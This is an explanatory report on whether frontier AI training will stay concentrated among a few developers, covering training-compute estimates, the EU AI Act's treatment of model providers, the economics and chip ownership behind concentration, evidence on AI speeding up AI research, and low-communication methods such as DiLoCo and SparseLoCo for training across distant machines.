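# Will frontier AI training stay centralised, and what would dispersed development mean for AI governance?

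## What does it mean to say that frontier training is centralised?

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability at a given time. Training one takes large numbers of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies do it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most other organisations that use AI rent or download a model that somebody else trained and adapt it to their own purposes. People who call frontier training centralised usually mean this arrangement. Much of AI policy depends on it, because a government that wants to test a new capability, or slow its spread, can deal with a few firms rather than thousands. But "centralised" can refer to who trains the models, where the machines are, who runs the finished product, or who decides what it does, and any of these can change without the others.

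### From training run to user

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that turns input text into a prediction of what comes next. The prediction depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In initial training, or pretraining, software feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It compares each predicted token with the real one and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Because the text itself supplies the right answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can use enormous quantities. The result is a base model, which has broad abilities but is not yet very useful as a product.

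Later training, called post-training, makes it one. Developers fine-tune the base model on smaller sets of chosen examples, or reward it for answers that human raters or automatic checks approve. This stage used to look like finishing work, but according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from it.

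The developer can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell hosted access, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Hosting the model lets the developer refuse requests, keep logs or close accounts. The developer can instead publish the weights, but then anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Either way, outsiders can adapt the model by fine-tuning it on their own data, writing standing instructions for it, or connecting it to documents and software tools. None of this requires repeating the initial training run, which has traditionally used most of the computing.

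### The size of a run

Researchers measure that computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the derivation that most people in the field still rely on. To process one token, a model with N weights uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much, or 4N. The sum is 6N operations per token. For a run over D tokens, total training compute C is therefore

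C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assumes a data-centre chip (Nvidia's H100) with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half its peak. At that rate, one chip would need almost four years, and a thousand would need about 34 hours. This is a modest run, since the EU's AI Act presumes a model to be among the most capable only once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, which would take the same thousand chips nearly eight months.

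The estimate is rough. It fits dense models, which use every weight to process every token; for models that use only some of their weights at a time, N has to be the number in use. Researchers have also counted N differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding weights (those that translate tokens into numbers and record their position), while later researchers included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this discrepancy. 6ND for the initial run also leaves out the computing that a developer spends on failed experiments or on generating artificial training data. The Commission asks providers for a figure accurate to within 30 per cent, which is about as much precision as one should read into any number of this kind.

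### A few providers, many adapters

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of a field in which a few developers make base models and everyone else builds on them. More than a hundred people, most of them at Stanford University, wrote the survey. It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It observed that researchers were already building almost all leading language systems on one of a few such models, such as Google's BERT. It also divided the route from raw material to user into five stages, each of which a different organisation could take on: data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment. Both improvements and defects in a base model would reach everyone who built on it.

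Industry was already doing nearly all the work of building foundation models, and most academic researchers could not afford to train one. Bommasani and colleagues expected the barrier to rise further, even for well-funded startups, and wrote of the "fundamental centralizing nature of foundation models". But they hedged this forecast by describing two ways to widen access. Governments could pay for shared computing facilities, as they had paid for the Large Hadron Collider, or volunteers could lend their machines, as they do for Folding@home, a project that simulates the movement of proteins. The volunteer route was still an "open technical challenge" for AI because the connections between volunteers' machines were slow. Two years later, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues judged in *Who will provide AI to the world?* that it was too early to tell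 whether base models would come from a few suppliers or many competing ones.

Lawmakers had to act before the answer was known, and the EU's AI Act is the best-documented case of the assumption entering law. The European Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, did not mention general-purpose models. It covered "AI systems", each with an intended purpose and a provider responsible for it. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, objected that the proposal wrongly treated the market as linear. They described seven common ways in which companies divide the work, including one where a contractor builds an entire system without legally becoming its provider. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already added general-purpose models to its own draft in May 2022.

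ChatGPT came out that November, during the negotiations. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recounts what followed. ChatGPT had no particular purpose, and its underlying model could also be used in other companies' products. Firms that built on other people's models argued that they could not answer for risks they had inherited. Model makers replied that a risk only becomes real in a specific product. Lawmakers did not want each side to blame the other, so they gave model providers duties of their own. The resulting chain runs from the model provider to the system provider who builds on the model, and then to the deployer who uses the system. *Recital 101*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, justifies the model providers' duties by stating that they have a "particular role and responsibility" because their models "may form the basis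 for a range of downstream systems".

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life legally begins when the large pretraining run begins. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 10-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet it. The main duties therefore fall on whoever carried out the initial run. This is sensible as long as there is one such party, regulators can find it, and the capability that worries them came from that run.

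Meyers and colleagues think the scheme no longer fits practice, since developers train models on the outputs of other models, download published weights and combine several models in one product. They want regulators to aim for "value-chain neutrality", meaning rules that do not favour one division of labour over another. Amazon and Microsoft gave the project support or input, and both have an interest in who bears the duties. But the description of the market does not depend on that interest, and Engler and Renda made much the same complaint three years earlier.

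### Development, services and control

So far, "centralised" has referred to who makes the models. A forum post, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates this from two other questions that are often confused with it. Development is concentrated if few organisations produce the most capable models, services if few companies run models for customers, and control if few people decide what the running models do. One developer could license its model to hundreds of hosting companies, which would leave development concentrated and services spread out. Or a few hosts could serve everybody while control stayed spread among millions of customers who set the tasks and did their own fine-tuning. According to the post, development was becoming concentrated, services were probably consolidating, and control remained fairly diffuse.

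A commenter objected that the three form a chain of dependence, because whoever has the hardware and the model can cut everyone else off, so customers have control only for as long as the supplier lets them. The post's author replied that Amazon owns the servers it rents out but depends on the revenue from them, and therefore lets customers run more or less what they like. Contracts and law could also protect a customer's control, much as they protect a bank account that the bank could technically freeze.

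The distinction is useful in ordinary business, where the customer decides, but the commenter is right about a serious conflict, where the host can switch the service off. The second situation matters more for policy, because rules on who may use a hosted model, and for what, work only if someone can withdraw access. Publishing the weights removes that possibility. Anyone who holds a copy controls it without needing the developer's permission, even though the developer remains one of the few organisations able to train such a model. A wave of open releases could therefore disperse services and control within weeks while leaving development as concentrated as before.

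### Parties and sites

Development can spread across organisations and across places, and discussions of "distributed training" regularly confuse the two. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many parties contribute computing power and how many locations it is spread across.

| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
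| **Many parties** | no example yet | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and contributors) |

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre but controlled the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, but that phrase has an older technical meaning, any run that uses several chips, so "multi-site training" is less confusing. Multi-site training does not disperse development. It lets the leading companies draw electricity from several places when no single place can supply enough, and Kryś and colleagues expect it to reinforce those companies' dominance.

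INTELLECT-1 is an example of decentralised training. Independent parties on different continents lent machines to train one model of about 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Centralised and decentralised runs can use the same low-communication methods, which let distant machines train together while exchanging updates only rarely, but the two kinds of run have little in common politically.

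There is a problem with the grid's lower right-hand cell. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as having no central coordinating entity, yet they also report that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. Someone may still decide which machines join and what each one does. It is therefore safer to define decentralised training as many independent parties contributing machines to train one model, which can be observed, and to ask separately who is in charge. The empty cell could be filled without any technical obstacle. Several governments or universities could jointly equip one data centre, which would have many owners but would still be a single building that is easy to find and inspect.

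### How the arrangement could weaken

The grid also deals only with single training runs, and a strong capability might reach new hands without a new run of frontier size. Taking this into account, there are four ways in which the present arrangement could give way:

- Many independent parties could pool their machines and train a competitive base model together.
- Developers could publish the weights of models close to the frontier, so that anyone could hold one without having trained it.
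- Engineers could join parts that different actors trained separately into one model stronger than any of the parts.
- Users could put several models to work on the same problem and get results that no single model among them achieves.

Only pooled training would replace the large company as the producer of the base model. Open release depends on someone paying for the training run and then choosing to give the model away. Models built from joined parts and groups of models working together fall in between, and how far they disperse development depends on where those parts or models come from.

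"Distributed capability composition" here means obtaining a capability by combining models or model parts that different actors built separately. "Distributed" refers to the makers, who may never have dealt with one another, and not to the location of the machines. The definition excludes pooling chips to train a single model, as well as a company running many copies of its own model. The term is not settled, and some work on software agents uses "capability composition" to mean combining tools within one system.

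The nearest established idea to capability composition is "patchwork AGI", which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind discuss in *Distributional AGI Safety*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They argue that this general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent hands out the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis, and the first assembles the text. Capability composition is broader in that it includes narrow abilities and the deliberate joining of weights, but it is also narrower because it requires separate makers. Tomašev and colleagues allow that the agents in a patchwork may all be copies of one base model, in which case the patchwork would still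 depend entirely on the company that trained the model.

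## Why do so few organisations train frontier models?

A company has to spend a great deal on a frontier model before it earns any revenue from it, but serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. Industries with this cost structure tend to have few producers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) applied this reasoning to AI and concluded that the market tended strongly towards concentration, despite fierce competition at the time.

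### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Korinek and Vipra distinguish three costs. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, paid once for each base model. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each area of use. Running the model adds a much smaller cost for each query. The more customers a developer has, the lower its fixed costs per customer (economies of scale). The developer can also spread its fixed costs over many products, because the same base model can check computer code and plan holidays (economies of scope).

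Some invented numbers show how strong the effect is. Suppose that a model costs $1 billion a year to develop and that each customer costs $20 a year to serve. The average cost per customer, with n customers, is then

$1 billion / n + $20

A developer with 10 million customers has an average cost of $120 per customer, while one with 100 million has an average cost of $30. If both charge $50 per customer, the larger makes a profit of $2 billion and the smaller loses $700 million, even if their models and engineers are equally good.

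On the same numbers, only a few developers can survive. If the whole market has 200 million customers who pay $50 each, $6 billion a year remains after the cost of serving them, which is enough to cover the fixed costs of six developers. If the fixed cost per developer rises to $3.5 billion and the market does not grow, the $6 billion covers only one. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force towards natural monopoly. They add that the market may grow too, and that nobody could tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

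Price competition makes survival even harder. When customers regard the models as interchangeable, rivals undercut one another until the price approaches the $20 it costs to serve a customer, and nobody recovers the billion. Korinek and Vipra saw signs of this in 2024, when prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Digital platforms went through similar years of losses in the 2000s, until a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

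The argument has since weakened somewhat, because serving customers now accounts for a larger share of costs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), after giving research the larger share in 2024. A big developer still has an advantage, but its average cost falls less steeply than in the example.

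### What a frontier model costs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Since 2023, each dollar spent on chips has bought 49 per cent more performance every year. Epoch AI reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which is close to what the two trends imply. At that rate, a developer needs about twelve times as much money for training after two years to stay at the frontier.

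The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. On the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed, the whole site could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under four hours. Developers now rarely publish the size of their largest training runs. If the trend in size has held, the largest runs of 2026 used about 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy Colossus 2 for about 16 days.

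Cost estimates are uncertain for the same reason. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost of a training run up to July 2026. That record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. This is slower than growth of 3.5 times a year, perhaps because the database has few estimates for closed models released since early 2025.

The final training run is only a small part of the expense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Spending has also grown rapidly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch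 AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion for 2026.

A rival that could pay for one frontier run would therefore still lack most of what the leaders buy, but it might not need all of it. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor that learns this can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. So the leaders' advantage depends partly on keeping their findings secret.

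### Who has the chips

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022. Chips it designed itself provide three quarters of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

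Ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models, however. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, while Google and Meta need many of their chips for advertising, content recommendations or, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI therefore also estimates how much each frontier developer uses, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Best estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
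|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together these come to about 6 million, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore puts the five developers' share at less than half. The other chips already run recommendation systems, image generators and smaller language models, among other things, but the world has enough hardware for more frontier developers than it has now.

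A newcomer would have to outbid current users for rented chips or build its own data centres. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. Hourly rental prices for chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even the five big cloud owners' investment of nearly $700 billion for the year would not meet demand.

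### Data, talent and revenue

Access to data used to look like an obstacle separate from compute. According to Korinek and Vipra, 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked the software OpenAI uses to collect text by 2024, while Google, Meta and xAI could draw on their own platforms. Developers have since come to rely more on training data generated by models. Korinek and Vipra describe this as replacing data with compute, so a shortage of text also favours the developers with the most chips.

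Skilled researchers also go where the chips are, because they want to work on the best models and with one another. A new company has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leading companies, and training new researchers takes years. The universities that would train them are losing their own researchers to industry, which took 73 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2022, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

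Revenue then pays for the next round. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and within weeks the company had signed for several gigawatts of additional capacity. SpaceXAI, which had more chips than it needed, also agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its older data centre, for what Epoch AI estimates is up to $15 billion a year, along with part of Colossus 2.

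These revenues bear on the question Korinek and Vipra left open. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Training costs grew about 3.5-fold a year. Revenue is not profit, but on these figures the market has kept pace with the fixed cost of training and could support as many developers as before. However, most of the new revenue went to OpenAI and Anthropic. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of those two companies' combined AI revenue.

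### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with better models than its competitors can use them to build the next version faster, and may pull further and further ahead. In 2024 this was mostly a forecast. The best evidence since then comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

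Staff at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

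The estimate is less firm than the headline suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders cannot check the central judgement. But the redaction fits the point about followers, since Anthropic evidently believes its rivals would gain from knowing what it has learned.

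Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. (Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If the two had contributed equally and compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.

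Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra puts the figure at about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Both numbers are uncertain, because the first depends on the model and the second on people's impressions of their own work. METR (2026) gives a more cautious figure in a July note. Anthropic was producing eight times as much code as before. If researchers had previously spent half their time coding, the same kind of model implies that coding agents alone would have multiplied their total output by √8, or about 2.8.

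AI tools that speed up research widen the leaders' advantage only to the extent that the leaders' internal tools are better than the ones they sell, or that they can afford to use more of them. The first condition clearly held in spring 2026, when, apart from some security work, only Anthropic's own engineers could use its best model, Mythos. METR's assessment likewise drew on data about models that Anthropic had not released. As for the second, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Few other research groups could afford that growth for long. Still, METR measured only one company's pace, so a widening gap between companies remains an inference.

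### Entry and exit

The history of the market gives some reason to doubt that concentration will last. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where users choose the better of two answers. The top models were so close that OpenAI's best would beat Meta's, in fifth place, only 57 per cent of the time. xAI had reached third place 17 months after it was founded, which Korinek and Vipra took to show how open the frontier was to anyone willing to spend enough.

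Other companies were already giving up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup with its own model, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying in the race played an important part in all three.

Whether frontier training is dispersing depends on how many companies can keep up as the frontier advances. The count of 14 is limited evidence of this because it uses a fixed mark, the original GPT-4, and more and more companies will pass any fixed mark as methods spread and chips improve.

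The group has shrunk again by that measure. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (spring 2026) counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model now costs, but only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, that lead the field. It attributes their lead mainly to the customers, investors and staff that success attracts. AI tools contributed less because, until recently, they were too weak to speed up research much. Meta spent heavily but never produced a leading general-purpose model. Chinese developers were about eight months behind, by the essay's estimate, and short of advanced chips.

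The essay's case against Google is weaker because it relies on an informal survey of programmers. Fewer than one per cent of them preferred Gemini, but by the essay's own account the respondents may have favoured Anthropic. Google DeepMind had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Google can pay for more with income from its other businesses. A safer conclusion is that the leading group grew from one company in 2023 to about five in 2024 and has since narrowed to two or three. The cases of Meta and xAI also qualify Korinek and Vipra's view of entry, because they show that a very rich company can still get close to the frontier by spending heavily, although money has not been enough to keep them there.

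### What could break the pattern

The leading developers may eventually have to slow the growth of their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple case from Epoch AI, they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would use about 80 per cent, and after that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Longer training runs would not solve the problem, because Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, although developers could spread a run over several data centres.

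If compute growth slows, or if each increase brings gains that customers hardly notice, the fixed cost of competing will stop rising and followers will have time to catch up. But based on Epoch AI's numbers, the leaders would already hold most of the chips by the time growth slowed, which would make them hard to challenge.

Cheaper chips help followers less than one might expect, because the leaders buy them too. At the recent rate of improvement, a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $150 million in three years, and better algorithms would reduce the cost further. More organisations could then train a model as good as today's best, but the frontier would have moved on. Large price falls would disperse frontier training only if the leaders stopped spending the savings on bigger runs.

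Governments could fund a competitor, similar to the shared facilities that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2021. So far, most public money has gone to chipmaking instead. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion for semiconductors in the United States, €43 billion in the EU and a $47.5 billion Chinese fund. The whole European sum would build little more than one gigawatt-scale data centre, and Anthropic alone now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. A large state could afford a frontier developer, but would have to treat it as a major national project and raise the budget every year.

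Competition law is cheaper to use. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four points at which large technology companies can hold back rivals: computing, data, model access and product distribution. Its main historical example is a 1956 settlement that required AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, to license some 7,800 patents free of charge. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 per cent. Korinek and Vipra likewise suggest that regulators could require developers to disclose model architectures and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools, and could also review mergers and the hiring deals that have replaced them.

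Forcing leading developers to disclose what they keep secret would let followers skip expensive experiments, so it could matter more than breaking up any company. But it would not give anyone chips, and careless or hostile developers would get the same knowledge. Korinek and Vipra accept that if AI comes to pose serious safety risks, safety will have to take priority over competition.

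## How can one model be trained across distant machines?

The five frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so in principle others could train a rival model on the rest. But those chips have many owners and are in many places. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, which is the main technical reason developers put them side by side. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to greatly reduce how much data the chips need to exchange.

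### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Most large training runs use data parallelism. Every node (a participating site or group of machines) holds a full copy of the model, and the nodes divide each batch of text between them. Each node uses its share to compute a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how changing that weight would affect the model's error. Before starting the next batch, the nodes average their gradients and make the same change to their weights, so their copies stay identical.

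The gradient is as long as the model itself, and the nodes exchange it after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over home internet connections for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a node with a connection of 60 megabits per second (Mbps) has to send and receive 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each:

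2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

At 8 days per update, 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange could take no more than ten minutes, the nodes could train a model with at most about 600 million weights this way.

Links inside a cluster run at up to 800 gigabits per second (Gbps), according to Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, compared with 0.2 to 100 Gbps between scattered sites. In ordinary training, every node must also wait for the last gradient to arrive, so one distant machine on a poor connection would hold up all the others. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026) reports that the slowest messages dominate performance at very large scale even in OpenAI and Microsoft's largest training clusters, which have trained the latest frontier models.

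### Exchanging less often

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind let the nodes work alone for hundreds of steps at a time. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave the method its name, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. One round goes as follows:

1. All nodes start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each node takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. Node i ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
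3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient. It sums up hundreds of steps, but the rest of the procedure treats it like the gradient from a single step.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k, for k nodes.
5. An "outer" update applies Δ to the shared weights θ. Every node receives the result and begins the next round.

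Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three nodes finish their steps with 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, and their average is 0.06. The simplest outer update would subtract this average from the starting weight, giving 0.94, the average of the three nodes' values. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds (momentum), so a weight that the nodes keep pushing in the same direction moves further. In tests by Douillard and colleagues, plain averaging performed poorly and momentum worked best.

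The main experiment used eight nodes, a model of 150 million weights and an exchange every 500 steps. The trained model had a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better). Ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of compute reached 15.30 and sent 500 times as much data. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. Giving each node a different kind of text also made little difference by the end of training.

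Exchanging updates only once every 500 steps cuts Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to about ten. That is still too long, and all the nodes still have to send their full updates at the same time and then wait. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments, which the nodes exchange one at a time while they continue training. Epoch AI estimates that this, combined with sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, reduces the bandwidth the nodes need by about a hundredfold in total.

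### Sending less each time

Most of the numbers in a pseudo-gradient are small, so a node can leave them out if it does not forget them altogether. SparseLoCo is a variant of DiLoCo built on this idea. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model of 72 billion weights over the internet, the largest such run by many parties at the time. After H steps, node r holds the weights θᵣ and calculates three things:

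Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sentᵣ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ − sentᵣ

Δᵣ is the same pseudo-gradient as in DiLoCo. The node adds it to eᵣ, a record of what it left out in earlier rounds, which it first shrinks slightly by the factor β (0.95 in this run). Top-k keeps only the k largest numbers, and Q rounds them to a few bits. Whatever the node did not send, including the rounding error, goes into the new record. Engineers call this error feedback. All R nodes then make the same update, with α setting its size:

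new θ = θ − α × (sent₁ + sent₂ + … + sentᵣ + … + sent_R) / R

Error feedback matters most for weights that need a small but steady change. If a weight should move by 0.02 every round and this is too small to make the top k, the record grows to 0.02, then 0.039, then 0.057. It can reach almost 0.4, so the change has a good chance of being sent eventually.

Lidin and colleagues divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes another 12, because 2^12 = 4,096. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending every value at 32 bits would need 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Positions take up most of the 896 bits. A more compact code could store each position in about 7.4 bits, but it slowed the system down too much to be worthwhile.

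The nodes also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data-parallel training. In Epoch AI's example, this would cut the upload time from more than 2,600 years to about seven months.

Downloads are harder to reduce, because every node fetches the compressed updates of all the others. Each node therefore downloads more as nodes are added, and Covenant-72B's training combined at most 20 updates per round. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model trained with DiLoCo, was 82.1 per cent.

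However, the reported time seems inconsistent with the stated limits of 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads per node. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 16 gigabits. Uploading it at 110 Mbps takes well over two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps takes about ten. The figures roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a node's eight chips. In that case, the run needed connections several times faster than stated, though still far slower than those inside a cluster.

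### Splitting the model between nodes

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every node to hold the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 671 billion weights fills more than a terabyte of memory, which rules out home computers however good their connection is. Covenant-72B required each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each node only some of the model's layers. A node runs its layers and passes the intermediate results, or activations, to the node with the next layers. After the last layer, the nodes pass information about the error back along the same chain so that each can adjust its own weights. A participant with only a few layers also cannot run the model alone, whereas every DiLoCo node has a complete copy.

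The drawback is that the nodes depend on one another in every step, so they cannot work alone for hundreds of steps. Nodes at the end of the chain wait for the first results, nodes at the beginning wait for the error to come back, and long distances make every wait longer. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles, and *notes on pretraining parallelisms* treats them as the method's main problem.

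Larger models ease the problem somewhat. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the data that nodes must pass on but quadruples the computing they must do, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. The startup Pluralis Research reduced the traffic further by compressing the activations up to 100-fold. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained a model of 8 billion weights in this way and another of 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines. Both models are small, but the method could matter a great deal for pooling home computers, because it removes the memory limit that excludes them from the other methods.

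### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, suits distant machines better than pretraining does. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Most machines can spend their time generating attempts. These machines need a recent copy of the weights but send back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is tens of kilobytes, while the full gradient of a model with 32 billion weights would be more than 100 gigabytes.

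In asynchronous reinforcement learning, nodes generate attempts with a copy of the model that is typically two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the new version downloads. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped post-train an existing model with 32 billion weights. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. This was partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that had all done equally well, from which the model could learn nothing.

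As developers get more of their improvements from post-training, more of the work can be done on scattered machines. But updating the model still requires closely connected chips, and INTELLECT-2 started from a base model that another organisation had already trained. Although Prime Intellect is devoted to decentralised training, it trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster, evidently because that was more practical when one was available.

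### What slow links cost

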